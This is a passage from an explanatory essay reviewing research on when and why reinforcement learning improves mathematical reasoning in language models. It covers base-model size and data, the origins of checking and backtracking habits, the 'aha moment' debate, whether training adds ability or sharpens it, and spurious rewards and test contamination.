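| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 88.2 → 91.7 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.4 | 91.6 → 94.4 | 3.4 → 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.6 | 92.9 → 95.9 | 4.5 → 27.2 |

Every model improved on grade-school problems, and some of the weakest gained more than 50 points. On AIME, the four models that started below 20% on MATH stayed below 1%, while all those that started near 30% or higher improved.

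Within the general Qwen2.5 family, the final AIME score rises with model size, from 0.7% for the smallest model to 27.2% for the largest. But Qwen2.5-7B beat Mistral-Small-24B, which is more than three times its size, and the mathematical version of the 7-billion-parameter model came close to the general 32-billion-parameter model. *DeepMath-103K* (2025) reports a similar gap between the general and mathematical 7-billion-parameter models, which scored 20.4% and 34.2% respectively on AIME 2024 after training on the same problems.

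Specialising in mathematics is not always enough, as DeepSeek-Math-7B's 0.6% shows. Zeng and colleagues think the Qwen2.5 models are strong partly because their pre-training data included synthetic text, which also led the models to check their own work. The kind of data therefore seems to matter as much as the amount, and the right kind can make up for a severalfold difference in size.

The result for Qwen2.5-7B fits poorly with the opening premise. Before training, the model gave about 3 right answers to AIME problems in 960 attempts. Training used only GSM8K and MATH problems, yet its AIME score rose to 15.6%. During training, it needed right answers only to easier problems from which it could learn something useful for the hard ones.

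Mistral-7B-v0.1, from 2023, is the closest published case of a modern recipe applied to an old model. It reached 75.0% on GSM8K, about what Phan and colleagues got from PaLM 2-M in 2023 with their own method. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on the harder MATH problems instead, it rarely earned a reward, and its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B did best on those same problems. So the recipe alone could not have enabled every 2023 model to solve AIME problems. But Mistral-7B was much weaker than GPT-4, and nobody has published the same test on a 2023 model of GPT-4's class.

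### Reinforcement learning during pre-training

Comparisons between finished models leave many differences uncontrolled. To avoid this, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained their own model and tested how early reinforcement learning begins to work. The model had 1 billion parameters, and they pre-trained it on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, saving copies along the way. They then applied GRPO to each copy, with 32 rollouts per question, until the scores stopped rising. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same copies on worked solutions, with and without reinforcement learning afterwards. When they tested the unfinished models, they put eight worked examples in the prompt so that the models would not fail merely because they did not know how to answer a question.

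After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, about a fifth of what researchers usually consider efficient for a model of this size, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone did as well as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though it gave the model no worked solutions.

Some runs on the earliest copies failed. Bansal and colleagues compared two runs on the 4-billion-token copy that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The rewards during training looked almost the same, but on new questions the failed run earned little beyond the small reward for correct formatting, and its pass@32 fell. The 18% comes from a run that worked, so a laboratory could not have relied on getting that result. By 10 billion tokens, this problem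 had disappeared.

Gains were smaller on MATH. Reinforcement learning alone still helped, but it stayed behind fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning throughout pre-training. To try to improve this, Bansal and colleagues pre-trained a model four times larger on the same text. It scored higher before and after reinforcement learning, but the gain from reinforcement learning was no bigger. They also pre-trained another 1-billion-parameter model with 10 billion extra tokens of mathematics and reasoning. This made the gain much larger, and reinforcement learning alone matched fine-tuning on worked solutions.

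This is the best evidence that data can matter more than size. However, some of the extra mathematical text was solutions to MATH-style problems, which also made pre-training more like the test. A laboratory that did not know which problems it would later train on might have gained less.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether more sampling can make up for a weak model. They compared 5 rollouts per question with 64, on easy and hard sets of grade-school problems. With 64, the model improved faster per question, but both settings ended at about the same accuracy, and 5 rollouts used less compute. However, the hard set contained questions the model had solved at most 8 times in 64, so 5 rollouts may still have been enough to solve many of them. Li and colleagues had more success by taking rollouts away from easy questions and giving the hardest ones as many as 93. This raised scores by 2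 to 4 points on average, a useful gain but much smaller than a better base model can provide.

Across all the copies, a higher pass@k before training was associated with a higher score afterwards, as the coverage explanation predicts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that, during training, performance tended to be lower when every rollout was wrong on a larger share of questions (a correlation of −0.86). Neither result proves that finding right answers causes the later success, because better models do better on both measures anyway.

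In the same study, reinforcement learning barely changed scores on six non-mathematical tests, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. The study used only small models that could write at most 2,048 tokens per answer, so it does not show when a model becomes ready for the long reasoning that AIME requires.

### Practising on problems just out of reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how large a jump in difficulty a model can make when working its way up from easier problems. They used artificial word problems, whose difficulty they set by the number of arithmetic operations. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. A solution counted as right only if every step in it was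 right.

These models could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations when given 128 tries, but almost never solved those with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on the 11-to-14 range raised pass@128 on both groups, by up to 42%. Training on problems that were too easy or far too hard did not reliably raise it. A model can therefore learn to solve problems it almost never solved before by practising on ones it can only just solve.

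In a second experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied what the models had seen in pre-training. They wrote the same arithmetic into two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school, and made one setting rare or absent in the pre-training data. When that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning could not carry the skill over to it. When it made up 1%, consisting of only the simplest problems, the models learned to solve problems in that setting with as many as 20 operations. Pre-training had to supply the basic elements but not difficult examples.

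Zhang, Neubig and Yue also studied mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning in which the model continues to predict text, but on material closer to the later tasks. With the same total computing, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. They connect this with other researchers' finding that Llama models, which usually respond poorly to reinforcement learning, came close to Qwen models after mid-training on reasoning data. This could partly explain why Tülu 3, which used Llama 3.1, gained so little.

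Because the experiment controlled the pre-training data, it shows cause and effect more clearly than any comparison of commercial models. But it used tiny models doing artificial arithmetic, so we can't tell from it what happened at OpenAI.

### Too weak for which problems?

How capable a base model must be to benefit from reinforcement learning depends on how hard the problems are and whether there are easier ones that lead up to them. A half-trained model with 1 billion parameters is good enough for grade-school problems, but Llama-3.1-8B, a finished model from 2024, was not good enough for AIME under Zeng and colleagues' recipe.

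The claim that earlier models were simply too weak is therefore partly wrong. They were too weak to start on AIME problems directly, but Minerva scored 33.6% on MATH in 2022, between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Mistral-Small-24B in the table. Those two models ended at 4.2% and 13.1% on AIME. If Minerva had followed the same pattern, the recipe would have raised its AIME score into that range, a real gain but far below R1-Zero's 77.9%. This comparison is rough because the prompts and models differed.

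If base models lacked mathematical text rather than size, laboratories did not have to wait until they could afford larger models. They could have added more of this text sooner had they known how much it would help. But some useful data did not exist yet. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic text to DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data, but the web pages it collected included many answers written by OpenAI's models. A laboratory collecting web pages in 2021 would have found far fewer such answers.

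This explanation fits the results on MATH least well. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Mistral-Small-24B gained 29 and 27 points on it, although part of this may have come from learning how to present an answer. Judging by those results, a model like Minerva was already good enough for large gains on MATH in 2022, yet the published attempts of the next two years produced nothing comparable. Even Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model, which already solved most of MATH, gained less than a point. It must have sampled plenty of right answers, so something else limited its improvement. One possible cause is the supervised fine-tuning done before reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B on short solutions first gave it a higher starting accuracy but a lower final accuracy, and that it then checked and reconsidered its work less often.

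## Checking and backtracking already present in the base model

Two base models can get the same score on a test even if one goes straight from question to answer and the other sometimes checks a result or gives up on an approach and tries another. Zeng and colleagues' experiment with short solutions hinted that this difference affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. If so, reinforcement learning may have succeeded from 2024 because base models had picked up such habits, which training could then make common, rather than because they were stronger in general.

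Training a model on its own right answers can spread a habit that helps produce them. Suppose a model checks its work in 10% of its rollouts, and that it is right in 40% of those and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 40 are right with checking and 180 are right without it, so checking appears in 18% of the right ones. If the model then learns to imitate its right answers, as in Zelikman and colleagues' method, about 18% of its next rollouts will include checking. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches 64% after four rounds, and a habit that starts in 0.1% of rollouts takes ten rounds to reach half of them. A habit doesn't spread this way if it never occurs or doesn't improve the success rate.

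### Four habits in a number game

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested the idea on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In one of their puzzles, players must make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They looked for four behaviours, illustrated here with that puzzle.

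| Behaviour | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Compares a result with what the problem requires | "5 + 3 is 8, and 8 × 4 is 32, which is the target." |
| Backtracking | Drops a failing approach and tries another | "30 + 25 is far too high. Go back and subtract instead." |
| Subgoal setting | Breaks the problem into smaller steps | "First make 8, then deal with the 4." |
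| Backward chaining | Works from the target towards the given numbers | "32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers must make 8." |

Countdown requires little mathematical knowledge, so a model can't do well just by having been trained on more mathematics. Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with PPO for 250 steps and 4 rollouts per puzzle. Both started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60% accuracy, and Llama at about 30%.

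GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified the behaviours in the answers. Before any training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the small Llama but still backtracked little, so size alone does not produce frequent backtracking. Qwen verified and backtracked more often as its accuracy rose in training. Later it stopped commenting on its results and tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

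This is only a correlation, so Gandhi and colleagues tested for cause and effect by giving Llama the habits before reinforcement learning began. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, and briefly fine-tuned Llama on these solutions. With the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama then did as well as Qwen or better. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification while the other two faded. Every set of examples included backtracking, so the experiment does not show whether verification alone would have been enough.

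### What the controls rule out

Seeing more Countdown puzzles or learning to write longer answers was not enough to explain Llama's improvement. Gandhi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning it on examples with an empty chain of thought, and separately on examples that replaced the real reasoning with the same length of meaningless placeholder tokens. In both cases Llama reached roughly 30% to 35% after reinforcement learning, about the same as without any examples. Training on empty reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it had started with.

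Claude's solutions might also have taught Llama the right way to solve the puzzles. To rule this out, the researchers trained it only on solutions that showed the behaviours but got the wrong answer. Llama did just as well as it had with correct solutions. But even wrong solutions contain valid arithmetic and sensible guesses, so Llama may have learned more than the four behaviours from them.

Another worry was that all the examples came from Countdown itself. Gandhi and colleagues therefore selected two sets of documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. One set was rich in the four behaviours and the other had almost none. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, and the researchers continued Llama's pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the copy trained on the rich set matched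 Qwen, while the other copy improved little. Both copies had received the same amount of mathematics in the same format, rewritten by the same model, so these factors don't explain the difference.

This last experiment matters most for explaining the timing, because it shows that ordinary-looking changes to pre-training data can decide whether reinforcement learning works. But 8.3 million tokens is tiny by pre-training standards, and larger amounts of mathematics may help without any selection for checking. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues used the same Llama-3.2-3B. Reinforcement learning raised its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, only from 6.4% to 10.0%. After further pre-training on mathematical web pages, reinforcement learning raised the score from 18.4% to 38.0%. When the further pre-training also included mathematical questions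 joined to their answers, the score after reinforcement learning reached 50.0%. They had not selected any of this text for backtracking, so the four habits are not the only thing Llama lacked.

The habits explanation can also fit with the coverage explanation, because checking and backtracking may be one of the ways a base model gets good coverage. Llama and Qwen started with similar average scores on Countdown, but their pass@k may have differed. A model that tries several combinations in one answer will sometimes solve a puzzle that a more direct model almost never solves.

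Experiments on competition mathematics give the explanation some support. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on long chains of thought from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and another on short ones from an ordinary mathematics model. Reinforcement learning then raised the first copy's score on MATH-500 by more than 3 points and barely improved the second's. This fits the suspicion that supervised fine-tuning held back Tülu 3.

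Yeo and colleagues also constructed long chains of thought by prompting an ordinary model for each step and OpenAI's o1-mini for the reflections in between. After reinforcement learning, a model trained on these chains scored 52.4% on MATH-500, compared with 59.4% for one trained on QwQ's chains. The first model's AIME score did not improve. Inserted reflections are apparently a poor substitute for text in which the reasoning actually changes direction.

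### The dispute over the "aha moment"

DeepSeek's researchers believed that reinforcement learning had produced these habits. *DeepSeek-R1* reproduces an answer in which an unfinished version of R1-Zero stops in the middle of an equation, writes that this is "an aha moment" and starts again. The researchers also counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became much more common after step 8,000. They took this as evidence that the model had developed advanced strategies by itself, given only the right incentives.

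Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 MATH questions and found that it already produced passages of checking and backtracking without any reinforcement learning. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Self-reflection also appeared in some answers from nearly all the other base models they tested, which came from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Reinforcement learning made this behavior much more frequent in R1-Zero.

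Both sides relied partly on counting words, which is a poor measure of checking. In another of V3-Base's answers, "Aha!" introduces a trigonometric identity, with no mistake involved. Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their list because it gave so many false positives, and even "check again" appeared in a routine instruction to try the next number. They therefore counted a passage only when both a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini flagged it. DeepSeek's list includes "but" and "however", which are common in any argument. R1-Zero's answers also grew longer, which alone would raise a simple count.

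Counting words such as "wait" can also miss real checking. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of R1 in which the model learned to correct itself in complex ways but never announced a discovery as R1-Zero had. When Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, its MATH-500 score rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but it used "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" no more often than before. They suggest that the model was too small, or had seen too many short solutions in pre-training, to develop R1-Zero's style.

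Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through 120 models and checkpoints. They examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 cases "wait" still appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens. The largest Open-Reasoner-Zero model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Its starting score was so low partly because the base model did poorly with that prompt. Similar phrases such as "hold on" did not replace "wait".

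Kou and colleagues also tried to teach the model the habit by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions in which many sentences began with "Wait". The fine-tuned model used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word had disappeared and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. A second run with a much larger generation budget gave the same result, so the word did not disappear just because space was limited. Training evidently keeps a habit only when it helps with the problems at hand, and this habit, or at least the word, did not help.

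These results are evidence against the strong version of the explanation, that no model can make large gains without visible reflection. They do not settle whether a model needs visible reflection for the hardest problems. The 18 runs used models with at most 32 billion parameters and did not include R1-Zero, whose base model already wrote "wait" and which later wrote it often.

### Whether the checking helps

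Reflection in the base model would probably not explain the gains from reinforcement learning if it were only a verbal habit. Kou and colleagues tested this with OLMo-3, which often writes "wait". They gave it the beginning of a correct solution, or the same text with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47.1% of the openings with an error and 19.9% of those without one. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The base model therefore already used the word in response to errors, though unreliably, and training made it more sensitive to them while adding some false alarms.

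This supports a compromise between DeepSeek's account and its critics', in which the habit of checking and backtracking can come from pre-training while reinforcement learning teaches the model when to use it. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) supports the second part with a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning can teach a model to backtrack efficiently, and that a base model can then learn the skill by imitating the trained model's reasoning.

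Other evidence is less favourable. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of a set of questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, and compared the answers with and without reflection. In nearly half of the comparisons, the reflective answers were no more accurate. But a model may reflect mostly when its first attempt has gone wrong, and those answers would have a low success rate even if reflection corrected some of them. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes research in which reflection mostly confirmed the model's existing answer, while training on reflective examples made its first attempts more accurate. Training on examples of checking might therefore help a model for reasons that have little to do with catching its own mistakes.

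The training prompt also affects the habits. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each with an instruction to reason, plan, write code, recall relevant knowledge, or use examples that did not exist. The copies ended with different mixtures of behaviours, including Gandhi and colleagues' four. All five still improved on MATH-500, from 55.6% to between 66.2% and 73.2%, so gains of this size do not depend on one mixture.

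AI classifiers can also be unreliable at counting these behaviours. Kou and colleagues had human experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. By the experts' labels, the share of sentences that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one AI judge's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, though another AI judge roughly agreed with the experts. Gandhi and colleagues used a single AI classifier to count behaviours, so their counts deserve some caution. Their main result is more reliable because it rests on Countdown scores, which a program can check.

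### Where the habits came from

The ability to correct a mistake and the habit of doing so unprompted seem to have different origins. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) measured the ability in 40 versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in pre-training. The researchers gave each version chains of thought that contained a mistake, added the word "Wait", and let the model continue. They used six sets of tasks, making 240 combinations of model and task set. In 231 of these, the model overcame a mistake in another model's reasoning at least once, and in 154 it overcame one of its own. Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of compute used in pre-training.

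One success is an easy standard to meet, and the researchers credited the model with reflection whenever it reached the right answer, whether or not it mentioned the mistake. They had also supplied the "Wait" themselves. Without that prompt, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 wrote the word only about once in 6,000 tokens, according to Kou and colleagues. So the model could often correct a mistake when prompted, but it seldom checked for one otherwise. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B also rarely reflected in its answers, although its internal activity already distinguished reflective text from other text.

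Base models seem to learn checking and backtracking from particular kinds of text. OLMo-3 wrote "wait" about once in 25,000 tokens after the main part of pre-training, and about once in 250 after mid-training, which included reasoning written by other models. Several other recent base models picked up the word in the same way. These models do little to explain why reinforcement learning on reasoning succeeded only from 2024, because the reasoning models whose output they learned from did not exist before then.

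DeepSeek-V3-Base is a better case because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, its training data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out. The paper attributes the model's ability to produce plausible solutions to the large amount of mathematics and code in that data, which gave it many examples of step-by-step reasoning. The paper adds that the model may also have learned indirectly from OpenAI models' answers on web pages in the training data.

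AI-written pages of this kind became common only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which makes them an attractive explanation for the timing. However, the models that wrote them came before o1 and mostly produced short solutions, in which, as Yeo and colleagues note, a model rarely checks itself. V3-Base could have learned orderly working from such pages more easily than backtracking. The output of reasoning models was not necessary either, since Qwen2-Math-7B, released before o1, also responded to DeepSeek's training. The explanation fits OpenAI's dates even less well. GPT-4 finished training before ChatGPT was released, so if OpenAI got its convincing results of 2023 from a model of that generation, AI-written web pages can have contributed very little. Measuring their effect directly would require pre-training one model with these pages and another without them, which none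 of these studies did.

The backtracking itself more likely comes from human writing. Yeo and colleagues searched OpenWebMath for phrases typical of "aha moments" and found many matches in discussion forums, where one person proposes a method, another points out an error, and somebody tries a different approach. A model that learns to continue such a thread learns to produce both the mistake and the correction. Forums make up much of OpenWebMath, so the matches do not prove that models learned to backtrack from them, but they show that such examples were available.

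### Could a laboratory have supplied the habits earlier?

Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 both came out in September 2024, but only Qwen checked and backtracked enough for training to work well on Countdown. The difference therefore came from how the developers had made the models, most probably from the data they used. This supports the claim that these habits matter, but it weakens the claim that they explain why reinforcement learning succeeded only from 2024, since a model from 2022 might also have had them.

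Mathematical forums are much older than language models, and OpenWebMath was available in 2023. The 8.3 million tokens that improved Llama amount to about six million words. In 2022 no model could have rewritten OpenWebMath's pages as well as Qwen-2.5-32B did, but a leading laboratory could have paid people to write a few thousand examples of checking and backtracking. The base model would still have needed enough skill to benefit from them. Laboratories with such a model mainly lacked the knowledge that these examples were worth having.

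OpenAI may not have needed to teach its model to backtrack, since Noam Brown and his colleagues saw a model do so once they let it think for longer. If the behaviour came from the base model, OpenAI's models were already capable of it by 2023, but their answers were so short that it had little chance to appear.

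## Whether the training adds ability or brings out what is there

If OpenAI's 2023 models could already backtrack, the training behind o1 may have taught them little new and only made them do reliably what they already did sometimes. Researchers have tested this idea on open models and still disagree.

The answer affects how we explain the timing. If reinforcement learning only brings out ability that base models gained in pre-training, the date of success depended on when those models became good enough and how long laboratories took to notice. If it adds ability, a good base model was not enough, and the training itself had to change.

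### Sharpening and expansion in numbers

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 20% of its tries and problem B on 0.1%. Two training runs each raise its average pass@1 across the two problems from about 10% to 40%.

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 0.1% | 10% | 61% |
| After sharpening | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| After expansion | 60% | 20% | 40% | 100% |

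An ordinary test measures only pass@1, which does not distinguish the two trained models. With 256 tries, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 23% chance of solving B. The sharpened model is more reliable on A on each try but can no longer solve B, so the base model scores higher from 19 tries onwards. The expanded model solves both.

The 0% is a simplification. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited tries any model would solve any problem. Whether a model "can" solve a problem therefore depends on how many tries it gets, and the dispute is about limits of a few hundred to a thousand tries.

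### The case for sharpening

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a base model solves a problem within a feasible number of tries, it already has the ability to solve it.
2. Within that number of tries, base models solve nearly every problem that their trained versions solve.
3. Training therefore adds reliability, and the ability itself comes from pre-training.

Most of the evidence for the second premise comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with the versions that Zeng and colleagues had trained, and added two trained models with stronger AIME results. They tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, as well as on coding and problems with images. They sampled 1,024 answers per problem on AIME 2024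 and 128 on most of the easier sets.

The trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few tries per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On MATH-500, the trained model solved five problems within 128 tries that the base model did not, but the base model solved all five when it had 1,024 tries.

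Yue and colleagues also tracked pass@1 and pass@256 while training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO. After 450 steps, pass@1 on those problems had risen from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 had fallen from 67.2% to 64.3%. On unseen problems of the same kind, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. PPO and four other algorithms gave broadly similar results in shorter runs. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers beat its base model at every k, which shows that the measure can detect added ability.

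*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses. It finds that training helps where the model's most common answer is already right and tends to do harm where right answers exist but are rare. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines models' internals and concludes that training changes which answers the models give but not how they represent arithmetic errors.

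### Similar gains without any training

If training only sharpens the base model's distribution, a different way of sampling from the base model should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. An answer twice as probable as another is then 16 times as likely to be sampled. Ordinary low-temperature sampling also favours probable text, but it works one token at a time, so it can choose a likely next token that leads only to unlikely solutions.

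Nobody can compute those fourth powers for every possible text, so the program approximates them. It writes the answer in blocks of 192 tokens. Ten times after each block, it picks a random point in the text so far, rewrites the text from there, and tends to keep the version with the higher probability. It needs no known answers, checker or training, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

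On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with plain sampling, 74.8% with this sampling method and 78.5% after GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone raised the score to 69.0%, which is two thirds of GRPO's apparent gain. On HumanEval, a coding test, the sampling method scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%, although the GRPO model had been trained only on mathematics.

The result does not carry over to harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same sampler on a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and compared it with low-temperature sampling. On MATH-500, the sampler recovered only 18% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, it gave no consistent gain, while reinforcement learning roughly doubled the score. More of the sampler's long answers also ended in repetition or without a result.

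Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the answers but replaced its first-choice token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, which was at about 4% of tokens. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, produced about a third of the gain by itself. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the score to 4.5%.

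Both sides can use this result. The base model can write 96% of a successful solution, which suggests that most of the skill was already there. But it does not make the remaining choices correctly by itself, and raising the probability of its most likely answers doesn't correct those choices.

### Random and wrong rewards

In 2025 a group at the University of Washington, with some help from Lambert, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with deliberately faulty rewards. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* gives the gains on MATH-500:

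| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 24.6 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 23.2 |
| A correct answer, with only one training problem | 21.4 |
| An incorrect answer | 21.2 |
| An answer in a box, right or wrong | 19.8 |
| Chance | 15.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had whatever produced the gain. The researchers traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of solving mathematics problems by writing a program and predicting its output without running it. The model did this in about 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, and its accuracy rose as it did so more often.

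The group suspected that random rewards spread the habit of writing code because GRPO limits how far one batch can move the model. Without that limit, the updates from random rewards should cancel out. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 85% can rise to 100%. The limit therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones, and writing code was already common. When the group removed the limit, the gain from random rewards disappeared.

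The effect was largely absent in other models, including Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the gains also mostly vanished on AIME 2025, whose problems were published after the Qwen2.5 models were released. So the experiment shows that one family of models can improve a great deal on one test without learning any mathematics, but it does not show that correct rewards generally work the same way.

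### Had Qwen seen the test?

Qwen2.5 may have done so well because its pre-training data contained the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. For problems from May 2025, after its release, it reproduced none of the missing endings.

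They then generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Rewarding correct answers produced steady gains and took Qwen2.5-Math-7B past their estimate of the base model's ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. These results are evidence against both the sharpening view and the claim that random rewards improve reasoning, although long arithmetic requires more care than insight.

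*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that faulty rewards make Qwen2.5 switch to retrieving memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that researchers have found contamination only in test sets, and it studies random rewards on training problems that the model had probably not seen. But memorised test answers are enough to inflate a score, so the main worry remains.

But memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated word problems and versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in pre-training. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not with random ones. Once mid-training had begun, some runs with random rewards also improved greatly. In one set of 16 runs on a fixed collection of answers, the best run went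 from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so the method was unreliable.

Mao and colleagues also found two versions of OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5% before training. After training with correct rewards, the best run of one version reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%. A laboratory that judged its base model by its score could therefore have missed how much reinforcement learning could improve it. This makes it more plausible that models before 2024 had useful ability that went unnoticed, though OLMo-2 came out only in November 2024.

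### Ability or lucky guesses

Contamination also affects the pass@k studies. A base model that has memorised an answer will probably produce it at least once in 1,024 tries. Qwen2.5-7B could complete 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems and 13.3% of the AIME 2024 problems from the first 60% of their text, so some of its success with many tries may have been recall.

Lucky guesses are a bigger problem. AIME has only a thousand possible answers, so a blind guess would be right once in a thousand tries, which is the base model's success rate on problem B above. In 1,024 tries, blind guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the answer at least once, not far below Qwen2.5-7B's 77% on AIME 2024. Real models do not guess evenly, and a trained model also gets lucky, but it spreads its guesses less widely. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 16 attempts by the base model produced 9.4 different answers on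 average, and 16 by the trained model produced 8.0.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) excluded lucky guesses by counting an answer only if the reasoning was also right. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, and used a small DeepSeek model to check each solution several times. The base model caught up as usual on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure, on both AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 tries. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have memorised.

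On MATH-500 the difference was small, and on Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues also used a model to judge the solutions, because there were too many to check by hand. DeepSeek had trained that judge on reasoning from R1, so it may accept a trained model's orderly solutions more readily than a base model's untidy ones. The researchers inspected some of the rejected solutions and agreed with the judge.

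Hand checks by Yue and colleagues, however, show that the base model's successes were not all luck. The team removed AIME 2024 problems that looked easy to guess and examined the hardest ones that remained. The base model had solved seven of these, and it had at least one sound solution to five of the six they could judge. The trained model had solved six and had a sound solution to four. These are too few problems to show how often luck decided the result.

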